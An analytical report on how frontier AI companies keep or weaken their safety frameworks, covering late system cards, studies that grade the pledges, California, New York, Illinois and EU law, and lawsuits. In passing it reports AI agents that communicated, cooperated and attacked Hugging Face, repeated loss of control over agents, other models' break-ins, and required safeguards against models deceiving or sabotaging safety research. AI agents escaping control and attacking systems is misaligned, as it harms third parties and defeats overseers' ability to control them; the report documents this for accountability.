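| OpenAI's deep research, 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Report came when access widened beyond the most expensive subscription |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card | None published | Not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
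| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | Not needed |

Google's case attracted the most attention. On 29 August 2025, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that Gemini 2.5 had been through rigorous safety checks.

Google and the parliamentarians disagreed partly about when a release happens. Google had said it would publish the report when the model became generally available. That happened on 17 June, so by Google's definition the report was two months early. The parliamentarians counted from the day the public could use the model, which made the report 22 days late. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because labelling a model experimental doesn't make it less useful to someone planning an attack.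 But the Seoul text doesn't define release or set a deadline for reports on individual models, so Google could defend its reading.

OpenAI's explanation for the missing GPT-4.1 report depended on the word "frontier". Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* noted criticism of the omission. One day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI does not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so omitting the report was consistent with the promise. This is a reasonable position about severe risks, given that OpenAI was already selling more capable models. But it lets the company decide which models need a report, and readers have no report to check when the company decides a model doesn't need one.

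The same announcement said OpenAI had published its findings alongside releases including deep research. The deep research report came out 23 days after the first customers got access, so OpenAI was presumably counting from the wider release.

More recently, the argument has moved from whether a company published a report to whether it applied the safeguards its framework required. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

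A report that arrives on time may still need correcting. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an important qualification to the alignment section of the system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies that made the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Meta published its framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind updated an existing one the next day. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, so it only had to report progress, which it did on 7 February (OpenAI, 2025).

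xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. That date, 10 May, passed without any announcement. The final framework is dated 20 August 2025, which is 102 days after xAI's own deadline and 191 days after the one it had accepted at Seoul. One could argue that a draft was enough to meet the Seoul deadline, but it is a stretch, since a document about models that do not exist cannot limit the risks of those that do. xAI released Grok 4 in the meantime, with no final framework in place.

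Other signatories did worse. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty still had no published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and they faced at most some criticism for it.

Meta met the deadline but replaced its document in April 2026 with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, introduced alongside a new model, Muse Spark. Anyone checking whether a Meta release complied with the company's promises therefore first has to establish which document applied.

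### Incidents and early warnings

The companies' frameworks have mostly tied public reports to releases, so those reports may not cover an accident involving an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned about it in stages. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in mid-August that more details had emerged since the first disclosure, including that OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated before the attack. OpenAI was then still promising a technical report "in the coming weeks".

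Companies may have good reasons to disclose an incident in stages, because investigators need time to find out what happened and victims need time to fix their defences. A longer delay can occur before a company notices an incident. Anthropic reported its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios. Anthropic might have taken longer to look if OpenAI had kept quiet.

OpenAI has also given warnings early. In June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. In December 2025 it announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*), and two months later it released the first model that it treated as High in that area. It warned about Astra less than a day after reaching its conclusion, and before it was certain. Although announcing a dangerously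 capable model is also good advertising, that seems an unlikely motive for holding back the company's largest training run, which would be expensive.

The Astra delay also reversed the usual roles of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, the same week OpenAI was explaining its pauses.

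Some delays have nothing to do with a company's thresholds. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess what the model could do. It released the model to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical. A government can therefore delay a release without any pledge, at least when the developer is willing to cooperate.

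### No known use of a competitor clause

OpenAI is the easiest company to check for use of a competitor clause, because it must publicly acknowledge any adjustment under the clause. Its August and September announcements about Astra contain no such acknowledgement. OpenAI instead argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, which is the ordinary test in its framework. None of the other large developers appears to have announced relaxing a safeguard under such a clause either.

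For the other companies, however, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence. Google DeepMind did not promise to announce that rivals' conduct had changed its own, and Anthropic would not need a clause to continue in a close race. A company that measures marginal risk also has no clause to invoke, and outsiders see only an ordinary launch.

Even OpenAI has little reason to use its clause, because its reviewers can take rivals' models into account without it. If a rival released a dangerous model without protections, OpenAI could use the clause to relax its own protections and publicly admit that it was lowering its requirements. It could also judge that somewhat weaker safeguards now met the existing requirement, which would be less public and involve fewer conditions.

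Individual cases can show that Google treated an experimental release as exempt and that xAI missed its own deadline. They are a poor guide to how often companies do such things, because outsiders learn of a case only when the company announces it or when something expected, such as a system card, is missing. If OpenAI's reviewers had decided in 2025 that a model fell just below the High threshold, or Google's had accepted a doubtful safety case, the result would have looked like any other product launch.

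## What studies that score the pledges have found

In three main studies, researchers graded companies side by side, using the same list of questions for each company. All three studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, and none gives any company full marks. But the graders worked mostly from what companies had published about themselves, so the scores are better evidence of what companies promise than of what they do.

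### How much the frameworks promise

METR compared twelve frameworks without grading them, so its comparison shows which subjects companies cover, such as testing timetables and oversight, better than it shows how firmly they commit. METR also notes that the frameworks' aims differ somewhat. NVIDIA's and Cohere's, for example, emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than only catastrophic risks.

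*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks as of October 2025. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, derived their 65 criteria from risk management in industries like nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the decisions. One researcher gave initial scores in three areas and another in the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

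In the revised version of the study, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, but this is still a reason to treat G42's high rank with some caution.

According to the study, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where the best practices would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. AI companies could probably adopt risk committees and internal auditors without inventing anything, since banks and nuclear operators have long had them. In risk analysis, the best practices would score only 39 percent, mainly because no company has quantified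 the risk it will accept or shown that its safeguards keep risk below that level. The methods for doing so may not exist yet.

### How a sentence becomes a percentage

One of the 65 criteria concerns what a company will do if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place. To get full marks, the company needs a clear policy of pausing development until it can. Graders choose from seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent.

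Stelling and colleagues gave 50 percent to OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at its Critical level, noting that OpenAI does not address withdrawing a model that is already in use. The criterion carries 20 percent of the weight of its subsection, which carries 65 percent of the weight of risk analysis, which in turn carries 25 percent of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

The criterion is therefore worth 3.25 points out of 100, and OpenAI's promise earned half of them, or about 1.6 of its 33 points.

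xAI also received 50 percent, although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Under the study's own rules, optional wording should score lower than a firm commitment. With only seven possible scores, two quite different promises can easily end up with the same one.

The weights are also debatable. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 percent for having its board or a risk committee make final decisions. That earned it 2.25 points, more than OpenAI got for promising to halt. A good committee is useful, but most people worried about dangerous models would probably prefer the promise.

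Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause. If Anthropic lost all its points on this criterion and nothing else changed, its total would fall from 34 to about 33 percent, so a reader who followed only the total might not notice that Anthropic had dropped its central promise. Other scores would also change, and some would rise. For instance, all twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic's current policy lets its external reviewers publish most of what they like.

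### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let the researchers score the old and new wording. They found several changes that weakened the commitments:

- xAI's February 2025 draft promised that external teams would test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications.
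- xAI's promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rates of 2020 to 2024. It removed the figure and the dates, and now compares progress with "historical rates".
- Google DeepMind had promised that safety cases would be updated through further testing. Now they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

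Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify a release by the model's marginal risk relative to competitors' models, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Under the old wording, an outsider could have tried to check whether research had doubled in speed or asked what a named council had decided, and the new wording makes both harder.

xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, also dropped those thresholds. The draft covered only future models and may never have applied to Grok 4, but xAI removed the thresholds around the time they would have become inconvenient.

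Stelling and colleagues accept that weaker wording does not prove weaker practice, since a company may be correcting a badly drafted promise. But they point out that outsiders cannot tell a correction from a retreat unless the company explains its changes, as Anthropic did for version 3.0 of its framework. They found optional language throughout the frameworks, especially in promises to pause. Companies also often promise to "develop" a safeguard without specifying what it will be.

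Words like "may" and "as appropriate" are sensible in a working document that helps a company learn to manage new risks, but they are a serious defect in a framework that is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to its word. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them accountable. But companies have also presented these frameworks to governments as commitments.

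Seven outside experts reached a harsher verdict in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

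Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, and the highest overall, a C+. Despite the retreat that alarmed the panel, its overall score barely changed, from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous December to 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Frameworks are only one of the six areas, and Anthropic may have gained in others by disclosing more. Because the overall score averages dozens of good practices, it is poorly suited to detecting the loss of one important promise.

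### Whether companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure what companies had done rather than how well they had drafted their promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator.

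The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent, one point ahead of Anthropic. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The companies did best on marking AI-made images and sound, averaging 92 percent. Automatic passes for companies that made no such models raised that average, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent.

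A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. This standard is fair for bounties, which attract few reports unless people know about them, but less fair for security. A company may have a good reason not to describe how it catches disloyal employees, and it had not promised the White House that it would. Three companies published enough to earn two of the three security points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves, but their zeros do not show that their weights were unprotected.

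Wang and colleagues were also generous in giving credit for constructive steps even if a company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. They did this because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

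Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this is decent agreement but leaves a lot of room for judgement. Scores also depend on how many indicators each topic has. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so a company that publishes thorough reports but neglects security will score higher than one that does the opposite.

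It is also difficult to know how much the pledge changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have advertised those anyway. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first companies to sign scored well because the commitments already resembled their normal business practices.

### Why the rankings differ

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Framework criteria, October 2025 | Index grade for framework, June 2026 | Overall index grade, June 2026 |
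|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Not graded | 16% | D | F |

Wang and colleagues awarded a full point for what they considered the minimum acceptable evidence, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with an ideal that they did not expect anyone to meet yet. OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 percent therefore do not show that its conduct sharply worsened within a year. The percentages are comparable only within a column, and even there the order of Anthropic and OpenAI means little when one yes-or-no answer or a single percentage point separates them.

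The studies disagree most clearly about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and Meta's describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on optional wording. The other two also give credit for work such as safety research and reports on particular models. The narrower study is better for learning what a company has committed itself to, but the broader ones are probably more useful for guessing which company would handle a dangerous model better.

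The evaluators agree that outsiders have too little to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most thresholds were vague and that few companies had firm plans for independent audits, and the institute's panel made the same complaints eight months later. The two sets of findings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the part of the index that covers frameworks, though the institute's own panel decided the grades.

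### How far to trust the scores

A company can score well by describing a bad process. Stelling and colleagues, for example, check whether a framework contains thresholds, but not whether the company has set them so high that no model will ever reach them. A company can also score well by promising more than it intends to do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. None of the three studies tests whether companies with higher scores later behave better.

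Graders must also decide which criterion a sentence in a pledge counts toward. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries looks like a measurable standard for a safeguard, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI zero for numerical safeguard thresholds and wrote that no company had specified any. They may have classified the limit as a measure of risk. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can dispute individual scores. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F.

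A panel with different views might also have given different grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. One of them, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published by the institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell may be right about where competition is leading, but OpenAI would dispute his statement, since its framework still requires adequate safeguards.

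Few companies seem to have responded publicly to their scores. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the index, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models checks the power of a handful of companies. Mistral has a point about scrutiny, since anyone can test a model they can download, but they can also remove its safeguards. Releasing open models also does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework. Mistral promised one at Seoul and had not published it when the institute graded the company.

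Wang and colleagues report that six of the first seven White House signatories replied when MIT Technology Review asked them in 2024 how they had met their commitments. Five of the nine companies in the institute's index completed its survey. For the first time, xAI did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not responding may have hurt its score, though the panel had many other complaints about the company.

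A better study would check companies' internal records, but almost nobody outside the companies can do that. The White House created no mechanism to monitor its 2023 commitments. The Future of Life Institute has to assume official company reports are truthful, and its panel found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so even good tests would have come too late to protect against problems during that period.

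The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) described the implementation of company frameworks as "mixed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites assessments by Wang, Stelling and METR, among others, and these three all rely on public documents. A newer index, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, has separate indicators for signing a safety commitment and for disclosing how it was carried out. This is an improvement, because a company can sign without doing anything more. But the listed source for the second indicator is progress reports on the commitments, and their reliability depends on who writes them.

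## Laws and lawsuits that hold companies to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly penalize a company for departing from a framework it wrote itself, so it can often avoid a penalty by revising the framework first. The EU's AI Act is harder to avoid because it also requires companies to reduce risk regardless of what their frameworks say. No court is known to have ruled that an AI company broke its framework.

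### What SB 53 requires

Suppose the invented company with the virology pledge releases its model with a score of 66 and no filter. It has then violated SB 53 as well as its own pledge. California has to prove only that the framework required a filter and that the company released the model without one, not that the model is dangerous. This is useful to legislators who do not know where the threshold should be. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices, while government bodies verify what they claim.

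California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its main duties on companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testers, revisions and models it uses only internally. The standard for the content is low, since a company that writes that it will use outside testers whenever it finds them helpful has described its approach.

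The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A rival's reckless release therefore does not reduce the risks the law covers, whereas it could under a framework that measures marginal risk.

A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. The duty applies once the company makes the model available to others, whatever it calls the release. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and the model was large enough to be covered, Google would have had difficulty relying on the word "experimental". However, the law exempts models that a company shares primarily for development or evaluation, and a company might try to stretch that exemption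 to cover a public preview.

For internal models, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over one qualifies if somebody is hurt. Otherwise, an incident qualifies only if it causes catastrophic harm or involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody. Under this definition, a company could lose control of hundreds of hacking agents and still plausibly argue that it had nothing to report.

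The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under half an hour. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. This may be more useful than the fine, since those employees are the people most likely to know what the company has not published.

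### Good faith and federal substitutes

SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exemption applies only to statements, not to failures to follow the framework. Suppose a company announces that a filter required by its framework is running, unaware that an engineer has switched it off. The announcement may be exempt, but the company has still breached its framework by running without the filter.

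Another provision allows alternative compliance with the incident-reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that means reporting to the federal government rather than the state. A developer that then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

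A state office, not the company, judges this substitute in advance. The provision applies only to incident reporting, so the company must still follow its framework.

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) had asked for something much broader, encouraging California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. Legislators did not adopt this proposal. If they had, the private framework that companies agreed with the White House in August 2026 might have replaced California's requirements for those companies with terms the public could not read.

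### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act contains the same basic duty as California's law to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. But the 72 hours start when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If engineers discover an incident and the company then spends two weeks deciding whether it qualifies, the New York report is due on day 17. The California report would be due on day 15 if the 15 days started with the engineers' discovery.

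New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may be able to tighten requirements without a new statute. However, the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so New York has fewer ways to detect a breach.

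Illinois, which kept the audit requirement, makes developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, and that a summary must be made public. Under the 2026 White House Accord, by contrast, auditors report to the company's own board. The framework and audit duties in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

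An auditor can establish whether a company ran a filter or skipped a test, but will find it much harder to judge whether the company kept a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

California may go further than either state. Legislators there introduced several AI bills on 7 December 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed two of them. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, while SB 27 would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research and delay their use of new models in that research. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies.

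### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. This duty applies whatever a company's framework contains. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Those that follow neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

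OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code went beyond the Act, so it had to show the Commission in some other way that it complied with the Act.

The Code also allows substitution on a smaller scale. It lists security measures for protecting models from theft, each with an objective. If a measure does not suit a signatory's organisation or computer systems, the signatory may use another that achieves the same objective. This resembles Anthropic's rule that new filters must be as robust as the old ones, except that under the Code a regulator can disagree that the substitute is equivalent.

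Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year, keep a change log and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to each update within five business days of confirming it. A report on each new model is normally due by the time the company puts the model on the market. It can be up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and promptly supplies an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. Deadlines for initial incident reports depend on the harm:

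- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The regulator therefore knows much more than the public, which receives summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine their providers only since 2 August 2026. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's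 maximum for a single violation. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### Rewriting the framework first

If the company with the virology pledge raises its threshold from 60 to 70 on Monday and releases its model on Tuesday, it probably complies with SB 53. The law does not prohibit a company from weakening its framework or require advance notice. The company must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, so the public might believe for most of that time that the old threshold still applies.

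The revision does not excuse anything the company did before Monday. Its framework must describe how it makes updates, so the company could breach the framework by skipping that procedure. A justification that misrepresents the risk could also be a misleading statement. These rules make it harder to revise a framework secretly or carelessly, but a company can still openly decide to promise less.

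The other laws differ mainly in what happens after the revision.

| Law | Outside check | If a company weakens its framework |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | Allowed, with a public justification within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | State office and attorney general; no compulsory audit | New rules from the state office might address it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Auditor applies the framework but also looks for material gaps |
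| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | AI Office sees the update within five business days; the duty to mitigate risk remains |

In Europe, the company would still have to justify the Tuesday release. The Commission could ask why a model that was too dangerous to release without a filter last week is acceptable without one this week, and could require the filter if the answer was unconvincing.

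In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission used consumer law to challenge a similar manoeuvre. It accused Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading lessons, of collecting customers' data under a promise not to share it, then rewriting its privacy policy and renting the data out. The agency considered it unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one. Gateway settled, so no court decided the point. The comparison is limited because Gateway's customers had handed over their data in reliance on the old policy, while people who start using a model after a company revises its framework may not have relied on the earlier version.

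### An ambiguous sentence as a defence

A company may not need to revise its framework if the wording is vague enough. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, Nolan reports. The Midas Project said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company did not appear to have put these in place.

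OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, which it calls "long-range autonomy". It said GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

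OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published its clarification alongside a model that complied only on the narrower reading. The defence also depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the model's long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

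If the case reached a court, a judge would have to decide what the framework meant. American courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could do the same here, though a framework is not a contract. Legislators also directed that SB 53 be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Without a rule of this kind, a company would gain a legal advantage by writing an ambiguous framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no ruling on the allegation is known.

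### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

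OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The attack itself is undisputed, but the parties disagree about whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading and its precautions inadequate, and no court has ruled on either question.

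The Unfair Competition Law gives Bonta some advantages over SB 53. He can ask a court to order restitution, the surrender of profits, and changes to how OpenAI operates, while SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework. The penalty per violation is smaller, at $2,500 for each defendant compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But if a judge counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion. California also does not need to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to deceive.

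Bonta may have another source of leverage. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting. OpenAI presumably cannot change those commitments alone, because it made them to an official whose approval it needed.

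Other states are also using deception law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they concealed ChatGPT's risks, including from children. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case could influence how courts treat a company's general assurances about safety, though it has little to do with frontier thresholds.

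### Suits by advocacy groups, customers and investors

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely mostly on the companies' own statements about the dangers of AI, such as Anthropic telling investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

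The nonprofits mainly argue that the companies' AI development is itself unlawful, including work on AI that improves itself, rather than that the companies broke a pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may still qualify, because California's supreme court has allowed organisations to meet this requirement by diverting their own resources to fight a harmful practice. No court had ruled, and no defendant had responded, when Bot Mutiny described the case a day after the filing.

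Companies can also be sued for slowing down together. In September 2026 subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. This is again only an allegation, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against any joint promise to pause, even one that would solve the collective-action problem Anthropic worries about.

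Investors have stronger rights than members of the public. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares under a prospectus sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in it, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If Anthropic had known in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated research and told investors otherwise, a buyer who lost money might have had a claim. No investor seems to have brought one.

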